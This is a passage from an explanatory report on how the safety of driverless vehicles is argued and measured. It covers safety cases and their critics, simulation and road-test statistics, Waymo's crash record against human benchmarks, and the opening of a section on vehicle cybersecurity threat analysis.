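The requirements also need a tolerable failure rate. Suppose that the criterion allows one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million miles of night driving, and that the taxi has to brake for somebody on an unlit street once every 1,000 miles. If all the risk comes from these encounters, the taxi may fail in one of every 10,000. That is ten failures in 100,000 encounters, and the engineers might allocate eight to perception, one to the decision software and one to the brakes.

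Perception gets the largest share because it depends on machine learning. York has a companion method for machine learning called AMLAS, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains using the example of a stop-sign detector. AMLAS has six stages, which cover the component's scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of camera frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The engineers turn these requirements into a minimum score on a standard accuracy measure. The detector must reach that score across 1,728 combinations of set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

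AMLAS also treats the data as a kind of specification, which has to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The taxi's developers would need many recordings of people in dark coats at night, but ordinary driving supplies few. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists a similar published safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

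A pedestrian detector can meet a per-frame accuracy requirement and still miss too many pedestrians, because its errors may persist from one frame to the next. If it misses 5% of frames at random, the chance that it misses somebody in 11 consecutive frames is about one in 200 trillion. But a dark coat stays dark in all 11 frames. A detector that always misses one pedestrian in 20 because of their coat, and always sees the rest, also scores 95% per frame, but its miss rate is far above the taxi's allowance of eight in 100,000.

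### The case for one pedestrian

With these pieces, the developers can assemble a small safety case. All of its contents are invented.

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Within its ODD at night, the taxi hits a pedestrian at most once per 10 million miles | The subclaims below |
| Context | City-centre streets up to 30 mph, lit or unlit, wet or dry; one named software version | ODD document |
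| Assumption | The taxi brakes for a person on an unlit street once per 1,000 miles, and the risk on lit streets is negligible | Recorded night drives |
| Subclaim 1 | The analysis covers every way in which the taxi could hit a pedestrian at night | Scenario analysis, outside review, crash records |
| Subclaim 2 | Perception recognises people in time in all but 8 of 100,000 encounters | Track trials with dummies in dark coats, simulation, road data |
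| Subclaim 3 | The decision software responds correctly in all but 1 of 100,000 encounters | Simulation, software analysis |
| Subclaim 4 | The brakes achieve the required stopping distance in all but 1 of 100,000 encounters | Wet-road brake tests, failure analysis |
| Defeater | All trials with dark coats took place on a dry road | None yet |
| Residual risk | The taxi cannot stop for someone who steps out less than 8 metres ahead | Accepted by a named manager, with reasons |

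If subclaims 2, 3 and 4 hold, the taxi fails in at most ten of 100,000 encounters, as the top claim requires. The addition is valid even if the failures have a common cause, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. The evidence for subclaim 2 is hard to obtain, because no test track can stage enough encounters to demonstrate a rate of eight in 100,000.

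The argument needs subclaim 1 because without it the taxi could satisfy the other three and still hit people while reversing. Bloomfield and Rushby would call it a side claim. They observe that in ordinary practice the subclaims often make the parent claim only likely. They want each step to be deductive, so that the parent must be true if the subclaims are. Where engineers can't achieve this, Bloomfield and Rushby want them to mark the gap and give it special attention. The subclaims in a deductive step can still be false, but a reviewer who doubts the conclusion knows that the fault lies in one of them.

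A full SACE case would start one level higher, with the claim that the taxi is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life. It would then need another branch for when the taxi is outside its ODD, for instance because fog thickens during a journey.

### Looking for doubts

A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. Testing only on a dry road is an *undercutting* defeater, which makes the evidence too weak to support the claim but does not show that the claim is false. Rain lies within the taxi's ODD, and headlights reflected from wet tarmac might hide a dark coat. The engineers therefore repeat the trials on a wet road, and the software first detects the dummy at 25 metres instead of 40. This result is a *rebutting* defeater, which is evidence against the claim itself.

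The engineers can respond by limiting the taxi to 20 miles an hour on unlit streets in the rain. At that speed it travels about 10 metres during its 11 frames and needs another 12 or 13 to stop, so it can stop within 25 metres. They test the limit and record both the defeater and their response to it. Most of the value of a safety case may come from prompting engineers to change the machine in this way.

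Assurance 2.0, the framework that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, makes this search compulsory. They also ask whether each item of evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of this weight, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is

[P(*e* given *c*) − P(*e* given not *c*)] ÷ [P(*e* given *c*) + P(*e* given not *c*)].

The claim might be that the taxi recognises people in dark coats, and the evidence might be a perfect run of trials with dummies in pale jackets. If the probability of a perfect run is 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.90 when it is false, the weight of the evidence is (0.95 − 0.90) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.03. The pale-jacket trials are almost worthless for this claim, however many there were. If the dummies wear dark coats, the probability of a perfect run when the claim is false might fall to 0.05, which would raise the weight to 0.90. Bloomfield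 and Rushby usually advise against putting numbers into the formula and prefer "low", "medium" and "high", which seems wise when the inputs are guesses.

The search stops when the engineers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt is left that would change the conclusion. Other doubts always remain, and somebody has to examine them and openly decide to accept them, as the manager in the table did.

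A safety case can also leave out a subject because nobody thought of it, and the American standard UL 4600 helps with this weakness. UL's *Intent and key principles* describes it as a claim-based standard that prescribes the topics a safety case must address. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes the two car standards on failures and intended functionality as insufficient from Level 3 upwards, and presents UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 as complements to them. The third edition of UL 4600, published in March 2023, added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

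UL 4600's lists of prompts are deliberately incomplete. Its scope clauses, which appear in GlobalSpec's *UL Standards & Engagement Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600*, describe the requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" and leave information security, apart from a general security plan, to other standards. A developer who answers every prompt will have a broad safety case, but it may still be weak.

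### How much confidence

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge an argument by its logical soundness, by probability, by how well it survives challenge, and by the risks that remain. Probability is the most tempting because it seems to offer a single number.

Multiplying the confidence in each subclaim gives the confidence that all of them are true only if the doubts are independent. If the engineers are 95% confident in each of the taxi's four subclaims, the product is 81%. If all the doubt comes from a single possible flaw, such as an unrepresentative set of night recordings, the subclaims are either all true or all false, and the correct figure is 95%. If at most one subclaim can be false, it is 80%. Multiplication also gives a lower figure for more careful work. If an engineer splits the same argument into 20 finer subclaims, each still at 95%, the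 product is 36%, even though the finer version may have exposed and settled more doubts.

With back-up systems, the error understates the risk instead, which is more dangerous. Suppose that the camera and the laser sensor each miss one pedestrian in 100. Multiplying the two rates implies that both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But if the laser also misses half of the people whom the camera misses, both fail once in 200 encounters, which is 50 times as often.

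In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby propose a way to calculate confidence in an assurance argument using only elementary probability. They choose the calculation for each step according to how diverse the subclaims are and how far they depend on one another. This avoids the crudest mistake, which is to use one rule for every step, but somebody still has to judge the dependence, and the method cannot assign a probability to a hazard that nobody has imagined.

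Another approach is to count the defeaters that engineers have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score in which 9|10 means nine of ten are resolved. Confidence should rise with each one resolved, but the score does not show by how much, and the unresolved one could be the wet road. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports considerable doubt among practitioners that anyone can obtain a reliable absolute probability for a whole case. It still uses Assurance 2.0 because the figures may help to compare one argument with another, which is probably the right use for them. A 90% figure for the taxi means little alone, but a fall from 90% to 70% when engineers discount one set of trials shows how much the case depends on those trials.

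### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the safety case as a form of argument. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, so engineers should instead try to show that it is unsafe, and start early enough to change the design. She also found little evidence that safety cases work. Most of the literature explained how to write them or gave opinions about them, and hardly any compared their results with those of other approaches.

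The best-known example of a failed safety case is that of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the fleet's safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. When the contractor handed over its work, 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

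Haddon-Cave complained more generally about long, obscure documents that outside consultants wrote with little help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He wanted short documents, written in-house and called "risk cases". His findings support Leveson's view of how safety case authors behave. They give less clear support for abandoning the method, because he thought a proper safety case would have saved the crew. One accident cannot show how often safety cases fail or how often they prevent disasters.

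Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They write that competent outside reviewers are a good defence but usually review the case only occasionally, and mostly near the end. They propose challenging the case from the start, with defeaters at every step and, if necessary, a *countercase* that argues for the opposite of the top claim. For the taxi, a separate team would try to prove that it hits pedestrians more than once per 10 million miles. This largely meets Leveson's demand that engineers look for danger, as long as the team has access to the data and nothing to lose by succeeding. Otherwise, the list of defeaters becomes more paperwork. Her question about results remains open, because Bloomfield and Rushby argue from practical experience and the theory of knowledge, not from accident records.

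UL 4600 offers weaker protection here. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. Developers don't have to make the case public. So the people best placed to find a technical flaw work for the company that wants to launch the taxi, unless a regulator brings in its own experts.

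Automation has made the paperwork problem worse. People had to write the Nimrod safety case, but AI can now generate safety documents. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that such documents can look coherent even if no human understands them.

### A general-purpose model at the controls

Engineers can write requirements for the taxi's pedestrian detector because it has one job, but a general-purpose language model that controls a robot may get a different job every hour. In November 2026, for *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave several models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and tested them on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted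 the task in ten new scenes.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, but its results varied widely by task. It had perfect scores at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a conveyor cart. No model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine, and across all the models only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. A safety case therefore needs a claim for each task. Even a perfect score in ten scenes is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four.

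Task success is also different from safety. A robot that leaves the laundry on the chair has failed without hurting anyone, while one that loads the dishwasher may have swung its arm through the space where a child was standing. The benchmark's success conditions cover only the dish and the rack, so a hazard analysis would have to start afresh with the people in the room. It also could not list the machine's options at each decision, as SACE requires, because a model that writes its own code has no fixed set of options.

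Evidence about the model itself is also scarce. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS primarily for traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, not for large language models. Its data stage assumes that engineers can specify and inspect the training data, which a robot maker who rents a model usually can't do. The maker could rely on a safety case from the model's developer, but Barrett and colleagues report that developers of general-purpose models do not currently supply them.

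The evidence a maker collects goes out of date quickly. On 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, against 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位. Each release may bring different hazards, so it needs a new safety argument. The notes and code that a model keeps from practice also affect what it does next, so the safety case has to specify those files as well as the model version.

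The connection between model and robot also matters. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, earlier models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes long delays between commands to slow reasoning and internet connections. A model that takes two seconds to send the next command cannot reliably stop a robot's arm before it hits someone.

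A developer could avoid part of the problem by relying less on the language model for safety. If a simple, separate controller limits the arm's speed and force and stops it when a person comes near, the main safety claim can rest on that controller, which engineers can analyse by established methods. The language model then decides which dish to pick up. The safety case still depends on the model's judgement for hazards that these controls don't prevent, such as the robot putting a metal bowl in a microwave oven.

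## What tests, simulation and road data can show

If a safety case includes the claim that the taxi's perception fails in at most eight of 100,000 encounters, engineers need evidence for it. Their main sources are mathematical proof, simulation, test tracks and driving on public roads. These sources differ in how many situations they cover and how closely those situations resemble real streets.

### Proof

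Formal verification checks every possible behaviour of a program, or of a model of it, against a precisely stated requirement. Suppose the taxi's decision software receives ten yes-or-no signals, such as "person in path" and "light is red". A tool called a model checker can explore all 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of these signals, in every order they might arrive in. It either confirms that the software always commands braking when "person in path" is on, or produces a counterexample, which a thousand track trials could easily miss.

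The proof covers only the signal, so if the camera misses a woman in a dark coat, the taxi may hit her even though the theorem is true. A proof that the taxi stops within 25 metres also assumes that its brakes can slow it at 5 metres per second squared, which they won't do on ice. A model checker can't check every image a camera might produce, because even a 100 by 100 grid of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images.

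In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) accept that complete assurance may be intractable when the range of inputs is this large. As partial remedies, they describe combining evidence from diverse methods and continuing to check the system during operation. Diversity matters because two methods that share an assumption can both give wrong results if that assumption is false.

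### Simulation

A simulator can test the taxi against thousands of pedestrians in dark coats without endangering anyone, but engineers still have to choose the situations. If the ODD has ten factors, such as rain, lighting and road type, with four values each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values, but they may still miss a fault that appears only when the street is unlit, the tarmac is wet and the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat.

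Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. They used both a fixed list of situations and open-ended traffic. The operational design domain (ODD) was urban streets at up to 30 miles an hour, by day and in fair weather.

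The test list had 14 situations. For one, a car cutting in, the distances and speeds came from 11,701 real examples. Each case was graded by how hard the automated car would have to brake, and sampling was densest among the hardest cases that a human could still manage. Autoware passed six of the 14. When a person crossed the road away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79% of cases.

The 14 situations represent crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county. This figure measures coverage of human crashes, but a machine can fail in ways that people don't. Autoware did so in the open-ended test, where it drove about 3,500 episodes through continuous traffic. When another car encroached slightly from one particular position at a small roundabout, the software replanned its path and froze. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

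Dangerous moments are rare in realistic traffic, so Liu and colleagues made them more common and corrected for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If simulated drivers run red lights 1,000 times as often as real ones, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. In simplified form,

crash rate = sum over crashes of (probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the simulator) ÷ miles driven.

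Autoware's estimated crash rate was about one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. This estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities used for real traffic.

Liu and colleagues checked their simulator by simulating human drivers alone. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types was close to that in the city of Ann Arbor. This is good evidence that the simulator reproduces crashes between human drivers. It is weaker evidence about how people behave near a car that freezes in a roundabout, and the researchers had no real data to check the simulated traffic density or speeds against. They also bypassed Autoware's perception by giving it the exact position of every object, so the test doesn't show whether it would detect a person in a dark coat. They name sensor realism and human behaviour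 as the main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

### Test tracks

Track tests use real tyres, brakes and light. Liu and colleagues drove a Tesla Model 3, running the company's Full Self-Driving software, towards robotic platforms that carried a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten trials, five in each of two situations. But a car that failed 45% of the time in one situation would still pass all five trials about one time in 20. Ten trials could only demonstrate the method, which is how the researchers presented them.

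By the same arithmetic, the taxi's developers would need about 37,000 encounters without a miss to support a claimed failure rate of eight in 100,000. At one encounter per 1,000 miles, that would take about 37 million miles of night driving.

### How far a fleet must drive without a death

Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of no deaths in *m* miles is then exp(−*rm*). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, a fleet has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate *r* would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

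exp(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *m* = ln 20 ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, brought this calculation into the debate about driverless cars. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got a required distance of about 275 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

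A single death raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. If the fleet is really only 20% safer than human drivers, it needs about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating any advantage. The required distance is shorter when the human death rate is higher. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an American rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which reduces the distance for a fleet with no deaths from 275 million to 224 million miles.

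### What earlier evidence adds, and what an update removes

The formula leaves out everything the engineers knew before the first mile. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge by starting with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates, and revising it as miles accumulate. An optimistic prior can almost entirely determine the result. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues introduced *conservative Bayesian inference* in 2011 to prevent this. Assessors state only the part of the prior they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with that part.

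Suppose that proofs, simulation and track tests make assessors confident, with probability θ, that the taxi's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate *r*. They say nothing else. In the least favourable case, the taxi's rate is exactly *r*/10 with probability θ, and otherwise a hair above *r*. After *m* miles without a death, the probability that the taxi is no worse than human drivers is at least

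θ exp(−*rm*/10) ÷ [θ exp(−*rm*/10) + (1 − θ) exp(−*rm*)].

If θ is 90%, this reaches 95% after 76 million miles, little more than a quarter of the original distance. If θ is 50%, it takes 300 million miles, and if θ is 20%, about 440 million. Weak prior evidence therefore doesn't reduce the distance required. The two 95% figures also mean different things, since the simple formula limits how often a bad fleet would pass, while the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about this particular fleet.

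Both calculations assume that the machine stays the same. If a new release changes how the taxi detects pedestrians, the old miles count as evidence for it only if the developer can argue that the release is no worse. Without that argument, the developer has to start counting miles again from zero. Suppose the assessors are 95% confident in the old version and 90% confident that the update did not raise its death rate. They can then guarantee only 85% confidence in the new version, because in the worst case the two doubts add up. After five such updates, the guaranteed figure is 45%.

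### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

No developer drove 275 million miles before carrying passengers. Waymo now has the largest record, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its researchers published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers covering 7.1 million miles in 2024 and 56.7 million in 2025, and the company applies the same methods to its current figures.

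Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It weights each area by its share of Waymo's miles, but lacks the data to match time of day. For its own cars, Waymo counts every crash in which another road user or object touches the car, regardless of fault, unless the car was parked in a valid parking space.

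The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that operators of Level 4 vehicles filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. The test for each incident was whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Of 736 usable incidents, 159 passed or might have passed this test. Waymo vehicles running without a driver accounted for 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles.

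| Comparison with human drivers | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's 2024 paper | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| | | Crashes with any injury | 80% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% (60–75%) |
| | | Crashes with any injury | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo's current figures | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% (79–85%) |
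| | | Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 82% (77–85%) |
| | | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals for Waymo's current figures can be derived from its crash counts by treating the benchmark as exact, so they don't include uncertainty in the benchmark. The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark.

The reductions differ by type of crash. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was only 48%, partly because a car can do little about the driver behind it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often, and the interval for the 40% figure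 includes zero.

Comparisons of particular crash types are less certain because they rest on few crashes. Teoh and colleagues found slightly more cyclist crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. Waymo's later data are more informative and suggest the opposite, with nine cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected.

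### Deaths

Differences in deaths are harder to demonstrate because deaths are much rarer. A fleet can demonstrate a large difference in a common event within a few million miles, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explained, but it needs far more for a small difference or a rare event. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

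Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Level 4 vehicles in the reports for 2021 to 2024. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, human drivers in the same places would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none, so the lack of fatal crashes was only weak evidence that Waymo's vehicles were safer.

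At the same human rate, drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles in Waymo's newer data. Waymo had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal, unless one is missing because the company could not obtain the police report. A fleet that matched human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. The data therefore suggest that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate, but they fall short of the usual standard of proof.

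Individual deaths can also be hard to interpret. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car in Dallas struck a man in August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count that ignores fault would include this crash, even though it provides little evidence about how the Waymo drove.

### The human benchmark

According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), crash rates per mile are comparable only if other things also match, including geography, operating conditions and how the benchmark was built. In San Francisco, for example, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives most weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh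 and colleagues use reported crashes across the whole urban area.

Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark and would be 47% below the lower one. The second comparison is deliberately harsh because it counts every injury alleged in a Waymo crash but only those human drivers' crashes that reached police files. Waymo's rate is lower in both comparisons, but how much lower depends heavily on the benchmark.

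Part of the difference comes from a correction for under-reporting. The federal regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without the correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that the rate may vary between cities. Waymo does not correct for under-reporting of airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on both.

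Raw crash counts make autonomous fleets look worse than they are. Operators have had to report even very slight contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Comparing the number of Waymo cars in crashes with the number of crashes involving human drivers also makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is, because an average American crash involves about 1.8 vehicles.

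Critics also object that the human average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. That is fair, but it leaves the "careful and competent" standard untested. The size of the gap is somewhat reassuring, because careful drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver to match Waymo's current injury rate. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles compared Waymo with drivers of recent car models, who make fewer claims than average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo still had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury.

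### Easy streets and empty cars

Waymo's cars might look safe because they drive where driving is easy. Its comparison doesn't cover freeways or snow. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. But a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, and dense city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Waymo's weighting by area corrects for much of the difference in driving conditions, but not all of it, because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit and hour for these cities.

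Crashes involving driverless vehicles cause injuries less often partly because many of the vehicles are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless vehicles in reported crashes had no occupants. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless vehicles, the figure rose to 44%, so empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it also has 82% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers. This is a strong reply because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

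### Rare failures and new releases

A good average crash rate can hide a specific fault. A crash rate for surface streets, for example, could not have revealed the fault that led Waymo to recall nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026. Several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

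The average also doesn't describe the software now on the road, because Waymo combines the miles of every release. Waymo says that splitting them would leave too little data for firm conclusions, and that it assesses each release separately before launch. At least a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026, when the fleet drove roughly 3.5 million miles and had two or three injury crashes each week. If an update doubled that crash rate, the increase would probably show in the data within about a month. But a doubling of serious-injury crashes could go unnoticed for years, so evidence about the worst outcomes of a new release has to come mostly from simulation and testing.

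### Who supplies the data

Most of this evidence comes from the operator. Waymo writes its own crash reports, measures its own mileage and chooses which results to display. In June 2025, it refocused its public website on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). These matter most for safety, but they are also where Waymo performs best. Data on milder outcomes can still be downloaded, and Waymo identifies each crash in the federal files so that others can repeat the analysis. Teoh and colleagues judged the crashes independently and reached a similar result, though they had to rely on Waymo's mileage data.

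The wording of crash reports can also introduce bias. Jang used a language model to classify the reports. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the operators' descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for that part of the analysis. Anyone who automates the reading of these reports should probably do the same.

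Outsiders can do much less with other companies' data.

| Operator | Published driverless mileage | What outsiders can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Detailed, by city | Crash rates by city, severity and type |
| Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023 | Limited, mainly through Californian regulators | Rough rates for San Francisco |
| Most others, including Zoox | None or very little | The mix of crash types, but no rates |

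Crash rates can differ sharply between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco and found that Waymo's rate was below that of human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's was well above it. These results are early, since Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles there and Cruise about 750,000, but they are a good reason not to apply Waymo's record to the whole industry.

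Jang compared the types of crash that automated vehicles and human drivers have, so that operators that publish no mileage could be included. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of the automated vehicles' crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. In the more serious rear-end collisions, automated vehicles were about an eighth as likely to be the striking vehicle as the struck one, while for human drivers the two are equally likely. The method cannot show whether a fleet is safe, because single-vehicle crashes would also form a smaller share of a company's total if its cars caused ten times as many sideswipes as human drivers do.

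Figures for supervised systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving measure the software and an attentive human together. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) adds that companies' recent disclosures generally use average human driving as the benchmark, rather than comparable vehicles or drivers. Teoh and colleagues want the federal regulator to require every operator to report mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. No national rule currently requires this.

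## Security and privacy

Crash records show how a fleet performs when almost nobody is trying to make it fail. *Security* means that a system keeps behaving as required under attack. A driverless taxi must still stop for pedestrians when somebody tampers with its sensors, and it must ignore commands from strangers. *Privacy* means appropriate control over information about people. Pedestrians cannot have complete control, because the taxi has to film them to avoid hitting them, but they can reasonably expect limits on who sees the footage afterwards, for how long and for what purpose.

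### From the camera to the company's server

Suppose a self-driving taxi brakes late for a woman in a dark coat. Its camera sends frames to the on-board computer, which detects her, applies the brakes and saves a clip. Overnight the taxi uploads the clip to the company's server, where engineers label it and use it to train the next version of the detector.

When an autonomous taxi films a woman at night, somebody could corrupt or misuse the footage at the camera, in the vehicle or on the company's server. An attacker might dazzle the camera, and even without an attack, the woman has been filmed without her consent. Inside the vehicle, delayed frames could stop the taxi from braking in time, and a mechanic could copy images of her face. On the server, an intruder could change the labels and make the next detector worse, or copy the clips and learn where she was that night. Driving tests would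 not reveal the copying because it does not affect how the taxi drives. The company could also violate her privacy by selling the clip, even if no intruder ever gained access.

### Threat analysis, from asset to treatment

Companies cannot wait for data on attacks before assessing risk, so security engineers start from what an attacker could damage. ISO/SAE 21434, the main standard for vehicle cybersecurity, sets out a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment. The procedure resembles the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 but deals with deliberate harm. ISO/SAE (2021) presents the standard as a common vocabulary and set of requirements for the whole supply chain. It does not prescribe particular technologies.

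Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, applied an extended version of the procedure to a planned Level 4 vehicle for public transport. They identified 14 *assets*, or things worth attacking, including the vehicle's processing of satellite positions. If someone corrupts this processing, the vehicle may leave its route, which is a *damage scenario*. The *threat* is spoofing, in which false data passes for genuine. The researchers drew a tree of the ways to carry out this threat and found six *attack paths*, including one through the vehicle's internal network.

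Analysts then rate the impact on safety, finances, operations and privacy. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that each rating must be severe, major, moderate or negligible. Analysts also rate the feasibility of each attack path by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Impact and feasibility together determine the risk. Treatment means reducing the risk, removing its source, sharing it with another party or accepting it. Benyahya and colleagues recommend strong encryption and a redundant source of position data to counter false positions.

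The lack of a human driver affects these ratings. Benyahya and colleagues found that the feasibility of the attack through the internal network could rise from medium to high if the vehicle were at Level 5 instead of Level 4, because there would be no operator, on board or remote, to step in.

A feasibility rating describes how hard an attack is, not how likely anyone is to try it, and it depends heavily on judgement. In the vehicle study, a software tool generated 550 possible threats, which the researchers cut to 40 by removing duplicates and threats that existing controls could handle. A mistake at that point could discard a real threat before anyone rated it. By the researchers' count, six of the seven steps they examined in the standard procedure rely on expert opinion. They scored the impartiality of their ratings at 0.5 out of 1 because some of their experts worked for vehicle manufacturers.

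### Why redundancy fails against an attacker

Engineers protect the taxi against random faults by duplicating parts, which works as long as the parts seldom fail together. An attacker who knows how to blind both the camera and the laser sensor can make them fail together at a chosen place and time, so multiplying their separate miss rates no longer gives the probability that both miss an object.

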